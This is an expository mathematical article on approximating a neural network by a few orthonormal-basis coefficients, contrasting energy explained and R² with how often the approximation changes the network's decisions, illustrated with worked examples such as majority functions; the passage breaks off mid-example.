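# Energy explained and behavioural fidelity when a neural network is approximated by a few basis coefficients

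## Writing a network's output as a sum of coefficients, and what the energy explained measures

A trained neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, and returns one or more numbers. Its formula has anywhere from thousands to many billions of fitted parameters, and reading them reveals little about how the output depends on the input. One can instead rewrite the function as a weighted sum of simple functions chosen beforehand, then keep only a few of the terms. Those terms are few enough to read, and they can show, for example, that one input raises the output by itself while two others matter only in combination.

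Writing a network's output as a sum of coefficients is a form of Fourier analysis. O'Donnell (2014) develops the method for inputs with two possible values in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, which most of the definitions below follow. Its use on neural networks is more recent. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, look for the few groups of words that account for a language model's output. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, fit linear and quadratic polynomials to an image classifier. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) sets out the same expansion for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The usual measure of how closely a few coefficients approximate the network is a share of its squared output, defined precisely below.

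### The inner product and the two standard bases

Everything starts from a probability distribution over inputs. Given one, the inner product of two functions $f$ and $g$ is the average of their product:

$$\langle f, g\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,g(x)].$$

A set of functions $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots$ is orthonormal if each has mean square 1 and any two different ones have mean product 0. If every function of interest is also a weighted sum of members of the set, the set is an orthonormal basis, and

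$$f = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i .$$

The weights $c_i$ are the coefficients. To find one of them, multiply both sides by $\phi_j$ and average. Every term on the right vanishes except the $j$-th, which leaves $c_j = \mathbb{E}[f\phi_j]$. Squaring the sum and averaging works the same way, since all the cross terms drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \sum_i c_i^2 .$$

This is Parseval's identity. The left side, the mean square output, is called the energy, and it equals a sum of non-negative terms, one for each basis function.

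Which basis is orthonormal depends on the distribution. Suppose first that there are $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and that they behave like independent fair coins. The basis functions are then the parities, products of the inputs in some subset $S$:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i ,$$

with the empty product equal to 1. Orthonormality takes two steps to check. In the product $\chi_S\chi_T$ any input that belongs to both sets appears squared and disappears, so what is left is the product of the inputs that belong to exactly one of them. Independent fair signs have average zero and so does any product of them, unless $S = T$ and no input is left at all. The degree of a parity is the number of inputs in it.

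Butler and colleagues use each sign to represent whether a word of the prompt is visible or masked. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) use the signs to represent the two-valued states of the neurons in one layer. In both settings, the full expansion is too long to be practical. A hundred inputs give $2^{100}$ parities, but only 5,051 of them have degree two or less, which is a large part of the appeal of low-degree approximations.

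For inputs that vary continuously the standard choice is a Gaussian distribution and the Hermite polynomials. With a single standard Gaussian input $z$, the first four are

$$h_0 = 1,\quad h_1 = z,\quad h_2 = \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt 2},\quad h_3 = \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt 6}.$$

O'Donnell obtains the Hermite polynomials by taking the powers $1, z, z^2, \dots$ in turn, subtracting from each its overlap with the earlier ones, and rescaling to mean square 1. With several independent Gaussian inputs, the basis consists of products of these polynomials, and the degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees. The sum of basis terms may now be infinite, but it converges in mean square.

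The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a good test case because many networks use it as their nonlinearity. It returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its mean square is 1/2, half that of $z$. Its coefficients at orders 0, 1 and 2 are $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, $1/2$ and $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.282$, with squares of about 0.159, 0.250 and 0.080. The squares sum to 0.489 out of 0.5, so a quadratic accounts for about 98% of the ReLU's energy, even though the ReLU has a kink at 0.

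### Truncation, and the majority of three bits

A truncation keeps the terms in some chosen set $K$, usually those of low degree, and drops the rest. The difference between the network's output and the truncation is the residual. It is fair to ask whether one could do better with the same terms by adjusting their weights, and Parseval's identity settles this at once. Let $g$ be any function built from the terms in $K$, with weights $b_i$. Then $f-g$ has coefficient $c_i - b_i$ on each kept term and $c_i$ on each dropped one, so

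$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \sum_{i\in K}(c_i-b_i)^2 + \sum_{i\notin K} c_i^2 .$$

The second sum does not depend on the weights, and the first is zero exactly when $b_i = c_i$. The truncation is therefore the best squared-error fit with those terms, and its error is the energy of the terms it leaves out. Adding a term later never requires refitting the earlier ones, and the best fit with only $k$ terms uses the $k$ largest coefficients in absolute value.

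Energy explained is the sum of the squares of the kept coefficients divided by the sum of the squares of all the coefficients. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean square output.

O'Donnell's running example shows all of this on eight inputs. The majority function of three bits returns whichever of $+1$ and $-1$ occurs more often, and its expansion is

$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

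The variable $x_1$ agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient, the average of their product, is $(6-2)/8 = 1/2$. The triple product agrees on two inputs and disagrees on six, so its coefficient is $-1/2$. Each of the four terms carries a quarter of the energy. Keeping only the three degree-1 terms therefore keeps 75% of the energy and gives the following values.

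| Inputs equal to +1 | Number of such inputs | Majority | Degree-1 truncation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The truncation is off by half a unit on all eight inputs and omits a quarter of the energy. But its sign is always right, which is enough to tell which way the vote went.

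### The constant term, and R²

One of the basis functions is the constant 1, and its coefficient is the average output. Energy explained includes that coefficient along with the others. R², or variance explained, leaves it out of both sums, so it measures only how much of the variation around the average the remaining terms account for.

For majority the two agree, because its average is zero. They come apart when the average is large. Take

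$$g(x) = 10 + x_1x_2 .$$

The squared coefficients are 100 and 1. Keeping only the terms of degree 1 or lower leaves the constant 10, which explains $100/101$ of the energy, or 99%, but has an R² of zero. The constant captures nothing about how $g$ responds to its inputs, and the 99% reflects only how far the average of $g$ is from zero.

Butler and colleagues use the version with the average removed, and define it for any approximation $\hat f$:

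$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2]},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. (They write sums over all masks in place of averages, which cancels in the ratio.) For a truncation that keeps the constant term, this equals the share of the non-constant energy. For other approximations it can fall below zero, meaning that the approximation does worse than the average output would; Butler and colleagues cite negative values for SHAP, a widely used method that assigns one score to each input.

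R² is usually less misleading than the energy explained, but it doesn't directly measure whether an approximation preserves decisions either. If the decision made from $g$ is whether the output exceeds 0, the constant 10 reproduces it on every input, even though its R² is zero. If the threshold is 10 instead, the same constant equals the threshold and gives no information about the decision.

### When the inputs follow another distribution

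The parities are orthonormal when the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, and both conditions are needed. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) states these conditions explicitly when applying the parities to Boolean decision functions.

Suppose the inputs are still independent but each is $+1$ with probability 0.9. The average of $x_1$ is now 0.8, so $x_1$ and the constant function 1 have mean product 0.8 instead of 0. The function $f = x_1$ has mean square 1, but its average products with 1 and with $x_1$ are 0.8 and 1, and the squares of these already sum to 1.64.

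O'Donnell fixes this by standardising each input. With mean $\mu = 0.8$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.6$, the function $\phi_i = (x_i-\mu)/\sigma$ has mean 0 and mean square 1, and products of the $\phi_i$ form an orthonormal basis again. In that basis $x_1 = 0.8 + 0.6\,\phi_1$, and the squared coefficients sum to $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, the mean square of $x_1$.

But the change of basis also moves energy between degrees. Under fair coins the product $x_1x_2$ is a pure degree-2 term, of which degree 1 and below explain nothing. Under the biased coins,

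$$x_1x_2 = 0.64 + 0.48\,\phi_1 + 0.48\,\phi_2 + 0.36\,\phi_1\phi_2 ,$$

and the terms up to degree 1 hold 87% of the energy, with an R² of 78%. The function is the same one. An energy share belongs to a function together with a distribution, and quoting one without the other is meaningless.

Correlated inputs are harder to handle, and inputs from real data are nearly always correlated. Reing and colleagues give an example with five inputs, where only four combinations occur in the data. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ take all four of their joint values, $x_3$ and $x_4$ both equal $x_1x_2$, and $x_5$ is always $+1$. The output equals $x_3$. On these four rows, eight of the 32 parities equal the output, including $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_1x_2$ and the product of all five inputs. Each of the eight has a coefficient of 1 when averaged over the rows, so their squares sum to 8, while the mean square output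 is 1. The squared coefficients therefore cannot be read as shares of the output's mean square.

Reing and colleagues restore the identity by setting the output to 0 on the 28 combinations that never occur and averaging over all 32. Each of the eight coefficients falls to 1/8, and their squares sum to 1/8, which is the mean square of the modified function. But $x_3$ alone equals the output on every row that can occur, and its term holds only one eighth of the energy. Their search procedure therefore looks for coefficients that are large and not redundant with simpler ones.

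One can also fit the weights directly by least squares on the real distribution, which keeps the fit optimal but loses the separate, additive pieces. Another option is to build an orthonormal basis for the real distribution by the same subtract-and-rescale procedure that yields the Hermite polynomials. This always works for a finite set of inputs, but when the inputs are correlated, a basis function no longer corresponds to one group of inputs, and its form depends on the order in which the procedure handles the groups. Most applications use a distribution with independent inputs, such as random masks, and accept that the energy share describes the network on that distribution.

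### Output, probabilities and decision

A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, for each class. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, and users usually pick the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on $m$, the first logit minus the second. The probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, the sign of $m$ determines the decision, and the margin is the distance of $m$ from zero, where the decision changes.

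An approximation can therefore succeed or fail separately at reproducing the network's real-valued output, its probabilities and its decision. Belrose and Rigg, for instance, separately report variance unexplained, accuracy and KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the majority example, the errors in output, probability and decision also differ. If we treat the network's output of $+1$ or $-1$ as a logit difference, an output of $+1$ gives the first class a probability of 0.73. On the same inputs, the degree-1 truncation outputs $+1.5$ or $+0.5$, which give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62. Its output is off by 0.5 and its probability by as much as 0.11, but its decision always matches the network's.

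Multiplying the network by ten also multiplies the truncation by ten, so the energy explained stays at 75%. The output is now off by 5, but on the positive side the network's probability is 0.99995 and the truncation's is at least 0.993, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.11 to less than 0.01. Adding a constant such as 10 to both logits changes neither the probabilities nor the decision, but it can push the energy explained for each logit close to 100%.

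The flip rate does not fall in step with the energy explained either. For the majority function, keeping only the term $\tfrac12 x_1$ explains 25% of the energy and gives the wrong sign on two of the eight inputs, a flip rate of 25%. Adding $\tfrac12 x_2$ doubles the energy explained to 50%, but the truncation is now zero whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. If a zero counts as $+1$, the flip rate is still 25%. Adding the third linear term reduces the flip rate to zero.

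Squared error and flip rate carry the same information when the network and its approximation both take only the values $+1$ and $-1$. The two functions then differ by 0 where they agree and by 2 where they disagree, so the mean squared error is four times the flip rate. Truncations seldom take only these two values. For the degree-1 part of majority, whose mean squared error is 1/4, the rule would predict a flip rate of 1/16, but the true rate is zero.

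By definition, then, a high energy share means a small squared error in the real-valued output, relative to the size of that output and averaged over the chosen distribution. The remaining questions are when it also ensures accurate probabilities or decisions, and whether the approximation still follows the network when a single input changes.

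## When a small squared error guarantees the same decisions

Energy explained does limit the number of changed decisions when the expanded function is itself the decision, with values $+1$ and $-1$. Let $f$ be such a function, let $g$ be any real-valued approximation, and take the sign of $g$ as the approximate decision. Where $f=+1$ and $g$ has the wrong sign, $g$ is at most 0, so it differs from $f$ by at least 1. The same holds with the signs reversed where $f=-1$. Every flip therefore costs at least 1 in squared error, and averaging over inputs gives

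$$\Pr(\operatorname{sign} g \neq f) \le \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2].$$

If $g$ is a truncation, the right side is the energy of the dropped terms. Since $f$ has mean square 1, this is also the fraction of $f$'s energy that $g$ leaves out. So a truncation that explains 95% of a decision function's energy changes at most 5% of its decisions.

The inequality comes from learning theory. In *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) wanted to predict an unknown $\pm1$ function from its values on random inputs. Their procedure, now known as the low-degree algorithm, estimates each coefficient up to a chosen degree by averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the examples. It then adds up the estimated terms and uses the sign of the sum as its prediction. Because the inequality holds for any $g$, it also covers errors in the estimated coefficients. Linial and colleagues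 allow half of the permitted error for dropped terms and half for estimation.

The method works only if the function has little energy at high degree. Linial and colleagues proved that this holds for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. With $M$ gates and depth $d$, the energy above degree $t$ is at most $2M\cdot 2^{-t^{1/d}/20}$. The result concerns growth rates, and its constants are poor. For 100 gates and depth 2, the formula guarantees 90% of the energy only once $t$ reaches about 48,000, so it gives no useful guarantee for such circuits with fewer inputs than that. Later researchers proved low-degree concentration for many other classes of functions, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts, and *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) still starts from the same link between concentration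 and learnability.

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) point out in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* that the inequality holds for any polynomial and any input distribution, so it requires neither fair coins nor an orthonormal basis. A mean squared error of 0.05 on real data therefore limits the flip rate on those data to 5%, even when the inputs are correlated and squared coefficients can't be read as shares of energy.

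The limit can be exact. Suppose $f$ equals $x_1$ when $x_2=+1$ and $x_3$ when $x_2=-1$, so that

$$f = \tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_1x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_2x_3 .$$

Keeping only the two terms that contain $x_1$ gives $\tfrac12x_1(1+x_2)$, which equals $f$ on half the inputs and is zero on the other half. The missing energy is 50%, and the flip rate is also 50% if a zero counts as a disagreement. More often the inequality is loose. For example, the degree-1 part of the three-bit majority misses 25% of the energy but has the same sign as the majority on every input.

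### Real-valued outputs and the margin condition

Most classifiers produce a real-valued logit difference and turn it into a decision only at the end. Expanding the final $\pm1$ decision instead of the logit difference would keep the guarantee above, but the decision is often a more complicated function. For example, the sum of 101 fair signs has only degree-1 terms, but the sign of that sum has terms at every odd degree up to 101.

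Let $f$ be the network's real-valued output, with the decision changing at 0, let $g$ be its approximation, and let $r=f-g$ be the residual. When the approximation flips the decision, $f$ and $g$ lie on opposite sides of zero, so $|r|=|f|+|g|$, which is at least as large as the margin $|f|$. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, build on the same observation to study classifiers that estimate a probability and compare it with one half.

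Now pick any number $t>0$. Each flip happens either at an input with margin at most $t$, or at an input with a larger margin, where the residual must exceed $t$ too. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of inputs with $|r|>t$ to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/t^2$. Together,

$$\text{flip rate} \le \Pr(|f|\le t)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{t^2}.$$

If $f$ takes only the values $\pm1$, letting $t$ approach 1 gives the earlier inequality, because no input has a margin below 1. For a general network, the mean squared error has to be small compared with the square of a typical margin near the threshold. Energy explained measures this error relative to the mean square of the output over all inputs, which a minority of very large outputs can dominate.

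We can prove a weaker bound without knowing the margins. Since $r^2\ge f^2$ on every input where the truncation flips the network's decision, these inputs together contribute at most $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ to the network's energy. If the truncation explains 99% of the energy, they contribute at most 1% of it. There can still be many such inputs if the network's output on them is small.

To turn the inequality into a rate, one must know how many inputs have small margins. The margin condition states that for some constants $C$ and $\alpha$,

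$$\Pr(|f|\le t)\le C\,t^{\alpha}\qquad\text{for all } t>0 .$$

Audibert and Tsybakov apply the condition to the distance between a probability and one half, and exclude inputs exactly on the threshold. The ordinary case is $\alpha=1$, in which the outputs have a bounded density around zero. A larger $\alpha$ means that outputs are seldom close to the threshold, and a smaller one means that they concentrate near it. When $\alpha=0$, the condition does not restrict the outputs.

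Under the condition, the flip rate is at most $Ct^\alpha+\mathbb{E}[r^2]/t^2$. Raising $t$ increases the allowance for close calls and reduces the allowance for large residuals. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t^{\alpha+2}=2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]/(\alpha C)$, and substituting this back gives

$$\text{flip rate}\le K_\alpha\, C^{\frac{2}{\alpha+2}}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2]\big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2}},\qquad K_\alpha=\Big(\frac2\alpha\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2}}+\Big(\frac\alpha2\Big)^{\frac{2}{\alpha+2}} .$$

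At $\alpha=1$ the exponent is one third and $K_1\approx1.89$, so halving this limit on the flip rate requires reducing the squared error by a factor of eight. At $\alpha=2$ the exponent is one half. As $\alpha$ grows, the exponent approaches 1, its value in the $\pm1$ case.

Much of the looseness comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for rare but very large residuals. Audibert and Tsybakov reach their fastest rates by bounding more than the average error. They use either an exponentially small bound on the probability of large errors or a bound on the maximum error. For example, suppose $f$ is a standard Gaussian and $r$ has root mean square 0.1. The formula gives an upper bound of 35% on the flip rate. But if the residual never exceeds 0.1 in size, only inputs with a margin of at most 0.1 can flip, and they make up 8% of the total.

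For some input distributions, the margin condition holds automatically. *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) restates a theorem of Carbery and Wright for log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a convex set. If a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ has variance at least 1, the probability that it falls within $\varepsilon$ of any given value is at most a constant times $d\,\varepsilon^{1/d}$. This helps even if the network $f$ is not a polynomial, because its truncation $g$ in the Hermite basis is. When a decision flips, the residual is at least as large as both $|f|$ and $|g|$, so the margin condition can be applied to $g$ instead, with $\alpha=1/d$. The exponent on the squared error then becomes $1/(2d+1)$.

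This proves that with Gaussian inputs and a fixed degree, flips disappear as R² approaches 1, but the bound shrinks too slowly to certify anything in practice. At degree 2 the exponent is one fifth, so a missing share of 1% contributes a factor of $0.01^{1/5}\approx0.40$, before any constants. Inputs restricted to $\pm1$ are not log-concave, and an example below shows that no such theorem is possible for them.

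### What jointly Gaussian outputs would give

Between a worst-case limit and a direct measurement, it helps to have a typical value. Suppose the network's output $f$ and the truncation $g$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The residual is uncorrelated with $g$, so $\mathbb{E}[fg]=\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, and the correlation between $f$ and $g$ is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}}=\sqrt{R^2}.$$

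Two such variables behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions separated by an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The projections have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each of that angle. The point's direction is uniform over the full circle, so

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{2\arccos\rho}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}.$$

The same expression appears in the study of voting. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) gives it as the limiting probability that the majority outcome differs between two sets of votes with correlation $\rho$, because the sum of many independent votes is nearly Gaussian.

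A sum of ten independent standard Gaussian inputs meets the assumption exactly. Dropping one input leaves an R² of 0.90 and flips 10.2% of decisions. With a hundred inputs and one dropped, R² is 0.99 and the flip rate is 3.2%.

The table compares this yardstick with two limits. Both assume only that $f$ is Gaussian with mean zero, and both allow any residual of the given size. The column "General limit" uses the formula above with $\alpha=1$. The column "Worst residual" gives the highest flip rate an approximation with that squared error can have.

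| R² | General limit | Worst residual | Jointly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75% | 56% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 45% | 7.2% |
| 0.99 | 35% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 0.999 | 16% | 12% | 1.0% |

At an R² of 0.99, the worst approximation copies the network wherever the margin exceeds 0.34 standard deviations and outputs a tiny number of the wrong sign everywhere else. All of its error falls on inputs with small margins, where flipping the sign adds the least squared error. A low-degree truncation is not designed to concentrate error this way, so the Gaussian figure is usually a better first guess, though the true rate can be higher or lower.

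Even under the Gaussian assumption, an approximation with a high R² can change many decisions. When the missing share $1-R^2$ is small, the flip rate is close to $\sqrt{1-R^2}/\pi$, so halving the flip rate requires cutting the missing share to a quarter. At an R² of 0.95, about one decision in fourteen changes. If the average output is well away from the threshold, the flip rate is lower than the formula gives, because fewer outputs are near the threshold.

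### An R² of 99.75% with a quarter of the decisions changed

Take fair $\pm1$ inputs and the function

$$f(x)=10.1+10\,x_1+0.5\,\chi(x),$$

where $\chi$ is a parity of many inputs other than $x_1$. Outside the constant, the squared coefficients are 100 and 0.25. The degree-1 truncation $g=10.1+10x_1$ therefore has an R² of $100/100.25$, or 99.75%. There are four cases, each covering a quarter of the inputs.

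| $x_1$ | $\chi$ | Network | Truncation | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 20.6 | 20.1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 19.6 | 20.1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | no |

The truncation is positive on every input, while the network is negative on a quarter of them, so the flip rate is 25%. Where $x_1=-1$, the truncation is the constant 0.1 and the network has the same sign as $\chi$, so their signs agree on only half of these inputs.

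Nearly all the variance comes from the jump between outputs near 20 and outputs near 0. That jump matters little for the decision, which is always positive in the upper group and depends on a term of size 0.5 in the lower group. The best bound from the flip-rate inequality is just over 50%, with $t$ slightly below 19.6, because half of all inputs have a margin of at most 0.6 while the standard deviation of $f$ is about 10. The flipped inputs hold only about 0.02% of the network's energy. For these inputs, the two logit differences give the first class probabilities of 0.40 and 0.52, so the KL divergence is small even though the decisions change.

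A version of this example passes any R² cut-off below 100%. For instance, replacing both 10s with 1,000, to give $1000.1+1000x_1+0.5\chi$, raises R² to 99.99998% but leaves the flip rate at 25%.

However, the input distribution matters. If a standard Gaussian input $z$ replaces $x_1$, R² stays at 99.75%, but the truncation $10.1+10z$ spreads its values out instead of placing half of them at 0.1. A flip requires the truncation to be within 0.5 of zero, which happens on 2.4% of inputs, and $\chi$ to have the opposite sign. The flip rate falls to 1.2% because few values lie near zero, which is what the margin condition requires.

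Replacing the truncation with a better linear function would improve the $\pm1$ version very little. As any one input rises, the output of a linear threshold rule can change in only one direction, so the coefficient of a parity is no larger in absolute value than the coefficient of any single input in it. If the parity has $k$ inputs, the squares of the rule's coefficients on those inputs sum to at most 1, so the rule's correlation with the parity is at most $1/\sqrt k$. With $k=100$, a linear rule can match the parity on at most 55% of inputs. Kalai and colleagues use the majority of the $k$ inputs to show that a small advantage of this order is attainable. In this example, then, the missing information does lie at high degree, and the R² is a poor indication of how much the decision depends on it.

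### Majority on many inputs

The majority of a large odd number of fair votes is an example of the opposite. Its degree-1 coefficients are all equal and positive, so its degree-1 truncation is a positive multiple of $x_1+\dots+x_n$. The sign of that sum is the majority by definition, so the flip rate is zero for every odd $n$.

The energy explained is nonetheless low. Yu (2026), in *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem*, gives the exact degree-1 share,

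$$n\left[\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\right]^2 ,$$

which is 75% for three votes, about 70% for five and 64.0% for 101. It tends to $2/\pi\approx63.7\%$. For large $n$, the truncation thus omits more than a third of the energy and none of the decisions. The Gaussian yardstick would predict a flip rate of about 21%.

The residual exists because majority jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at a tie, which a straight line cannot do. The line's output is too small in magnitude just past a tie and too large after a landslide, but its sign always matches the majority.

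Yu also proves that if no single input has a large degree-1 coefficient, the degree-1 share of a $\pm1$ function can't noticeably exceed $2/\pi$. Let $Z$ be the degree-1 part of $f$ and $s^2$ its energy. Then $s^2=\mathbb{E}[fZ]\le\mathbb{E}|Z|$, because $f$ is $\pm1$. With no dominant coefficient, $Z$ is nearly Gaussian, so $\mathbb{E}|Z|\approx s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and hence $s^2\le 2/\pi$, up to a small correction. The inequality $\mathbb{E}[fZ]\le\mathbb{E}|Z|$ is an equality exactly when $f$ always has the sign of $Z$. So for a decision that spreads its dependence over many inputs, a degree-1 share of 64% is close to the maximum, though far below 100%, and means that a linear rule gets nearly every case right.

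According to *Linear Sketching over $\mathbb F_2$* (2016), the energy of majority at odd degree $k$ is about $(2/\pi)^{3/2}k^{-3/2}$. Summed over the higher odd degrees, the energy above degree $k$ is about $0.51/\sqrt k$. Reaching a conventional target of 95% of the energy therefore requires all terms up to a degree of about 100, and reaching 99% requires all terms up to a degree of roughly 2,600. The higher-degree terms cannot improve on the decisions of the linear term.

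Some of them make the decisions worse. In the limit of many votes, majority becomes the sign of a single standard Gaussian $z$, and its Hermite truncation at degree 3 is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{z\,(9-z^2)}{6}.$$

The energy explained rises from 64% to 74%, but the cubic crosses zero at $z=\pm3$ and has the wrong sign beyond those points, on 0.27% of inputs. So adding an exact term to a truncation can increase the flip rate from zero, even though it always reduces the squared error.

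### Absolute error in place of squared error

The cubic is the best squared-error fit to the sign of $z$ among all polynomials of degree 3 or less, but it classifies worse than $z$, which is also one of those polynomials. Squared error penalises an output of 3 where the target is 1, even though the decision is right, and the cubic reduces that penalty by bending down.

Kalai and colleagues analysed fitting by absolute error instead. They studied agnostic learning, where the labels $y=\pm1$ may be arbitrary and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best rule in some simple class. This setting applies directly to explaining a network if $y$ is the network's decision. The error rate of the best rule, written opt, is then the lowest flip rate that any rule in the class can achieve.

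Their procedure has two steps:

1. Find the polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d$ with the smallest average $|p(x)-y|$ over the examples.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ between $-1$ and $1$ that gives the fewest errors on the examples, and decide by the sign of $p(x)-t$.

If each rule in the class has a degree-$d$ polynomial that approximates it with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, then given enough examples the expected flip rate is at most $\text{opt}+\varepsilon$. For the low-degree algorithm, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound of $8\,\text{opt}+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ again covers approximation and sampling error. When the best simple rule disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the first bound is 5% plus $\varepsilon$ and the second is 40% plus $\varepsilon$. Both are upper limits, so a truncation may do much better than 40% in a given case.

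The proof shows why the factor of 8 disappears. Suppose we pick the threshold $t$ uniformly at random between $-1$ and $1$. The rule errs on an input only if $t$ falls between $p(x)$ and $y$, which has probability at most $|p(x)-y|/2$. The best threshold does at least as well as a random one does on average, so the flip rate on the examples is at most half the mean absolute error. Let $c$ be the best rule and $p^*$ its polynomial approximation. The fitted $p$ has no larger mean absolute error than $p^*$, whose error is at most the mean of $|y-c|$ plus the mean of $|c-p^*|$. The first mean is $2\,\text{opt}$, because $y$ and $c$ differ by 2 wherever they disagree, and the second is at most $\varepsilon$. Half the total is at most $\text{opt}+\varepsilon/2$, which leaves room for sampling error.

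With squared error, splitting the error in the same way introduces an extra factor of 2, and each disagreement between $y$ and $c$ contributes 4 instead of 2. The result is $8\,\text{opt}$, with no halving at the end. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by changing one label. This changes the squared error by $4|p(x)|$, which can be very large, but the absolute error by at most 2. A few inputs on which the network departs from a simple rule can therefore distort a squared-error fit much more than an absolute-error fit.

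Bounding absolute error also requires fewer terms than bounding squared error. For halfspaces, which are decisions made by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, Kalai and colleagues needed a degree of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ because they bounded the squared error first. *Tight Bounds on $\ell_1$ Approximation and Learning of Self-Bounding Functions* (2014) reduces this to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ by bounding the absolute error directly. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the two expressions are 10,000 and about 230, without their constants. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) still starts from the regression method and states its condition in absolute error.

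Absolute error is not a count of flips either, and it does not win every time. Consider the AND of four fair inputs, which is $+1$ when all four are $+1$ and $-1$ on the other 15 combinations. A linear rule reproduces it exactly: compare $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$ with 3. The degree-1 truncation is

$$-0.875+0.125\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4),$$

which is $-0.375$ when all four inputs are $+1$. It is negative everywhere and gets that one combination wrong. Moving the threshold from 0 to $-0.5$ repairs it, since the next highest value is $-0.625$. The best linear fit in absolute error is the constant $-1$, which makes the same mistake, and no useful threshold exists for a constant.

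Kalai and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds when the absolute error is replaced by the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,p(x))$, which support vector machines use. The hinge loss is zero for any output that has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. On the AND function, the linear polynomial $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-3$ has zero hinge loss and makes no errors with the threshold at 0.

These fits lose the separate, additive coefficients of an orthonormal expansion. Anyone who wants to know how the network's output divides among groups of inputs still needs those coefficients. If the goal is a short polynomial that reproduces the network's decisions, it makes more sense to fit the decisions directly, or at least to choose the truncation's threshold separately and count how many decisions change.

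## Decision thresholds at jumps and flat stretches of the output

The margin condition requires that few outputs lie close to the decision threshold. If a sizeable share of inputs has outputs exactly on the threshold, the flip rate can stay high no matter how small the squared error becomes. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) showed this for engineering models, where the decision is whether a system fails.

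Engineers describe such a system by a function $g$ of its uncertain inputs, for example loads and material strengths, and count it as failed when $g$ is negative. The failure probability is the share of inputs that make $g$ negative. Engineers can estimate it by running the model on random inputs, but a single run can take hours, and estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% takes about 100,000 runs, according to a formula in Sudret's *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2011). Many engineers therefore fit a polynomial to a small number of runs and count how often the polynomial is negative. This polynomial is often a truncation in an orthonormal basis, which consists of the Legendre polynomials when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

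### Approximations that converge while the decision stays wrong

Li and Xiu's simplest example is the function $g=0$. It is never negative, so the failure probability is 0. Approximate it by

$$g_N=-\frac1N .$$

The error is $1/N$ at every input, so it goes to zero both in mean square and in the worst case. But $g_N$ is negative everywhere, so the estimated failure probability is 1 for every $N$. If the approximation is $\sin(kZ)/N$ instead, where $Z$ is the input and $k$ a frequency, the estimate is about 1/2. The estimate here depends only on the sign of the error, which does not change as the error shrinks.

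A constant function has no variance, so R² is undefined for it, and one might dismiss the example for that reason. Li and Xiu's other example does not have this problem. Let $Z$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$, and let $g$ be $-1$ when $Z$ is negative and 0 when $Z$ is positive. The failure probability is 1/2. The degree-1 Legendre truncation is $-0.5+0.75Z$, which is negative for all $Z$ below 2/3, so it puts the failure probability at 5/6. The degree-3 truncation is approximately

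$$-0.5+1.406\,Z-1.094\,Z^3 .$$

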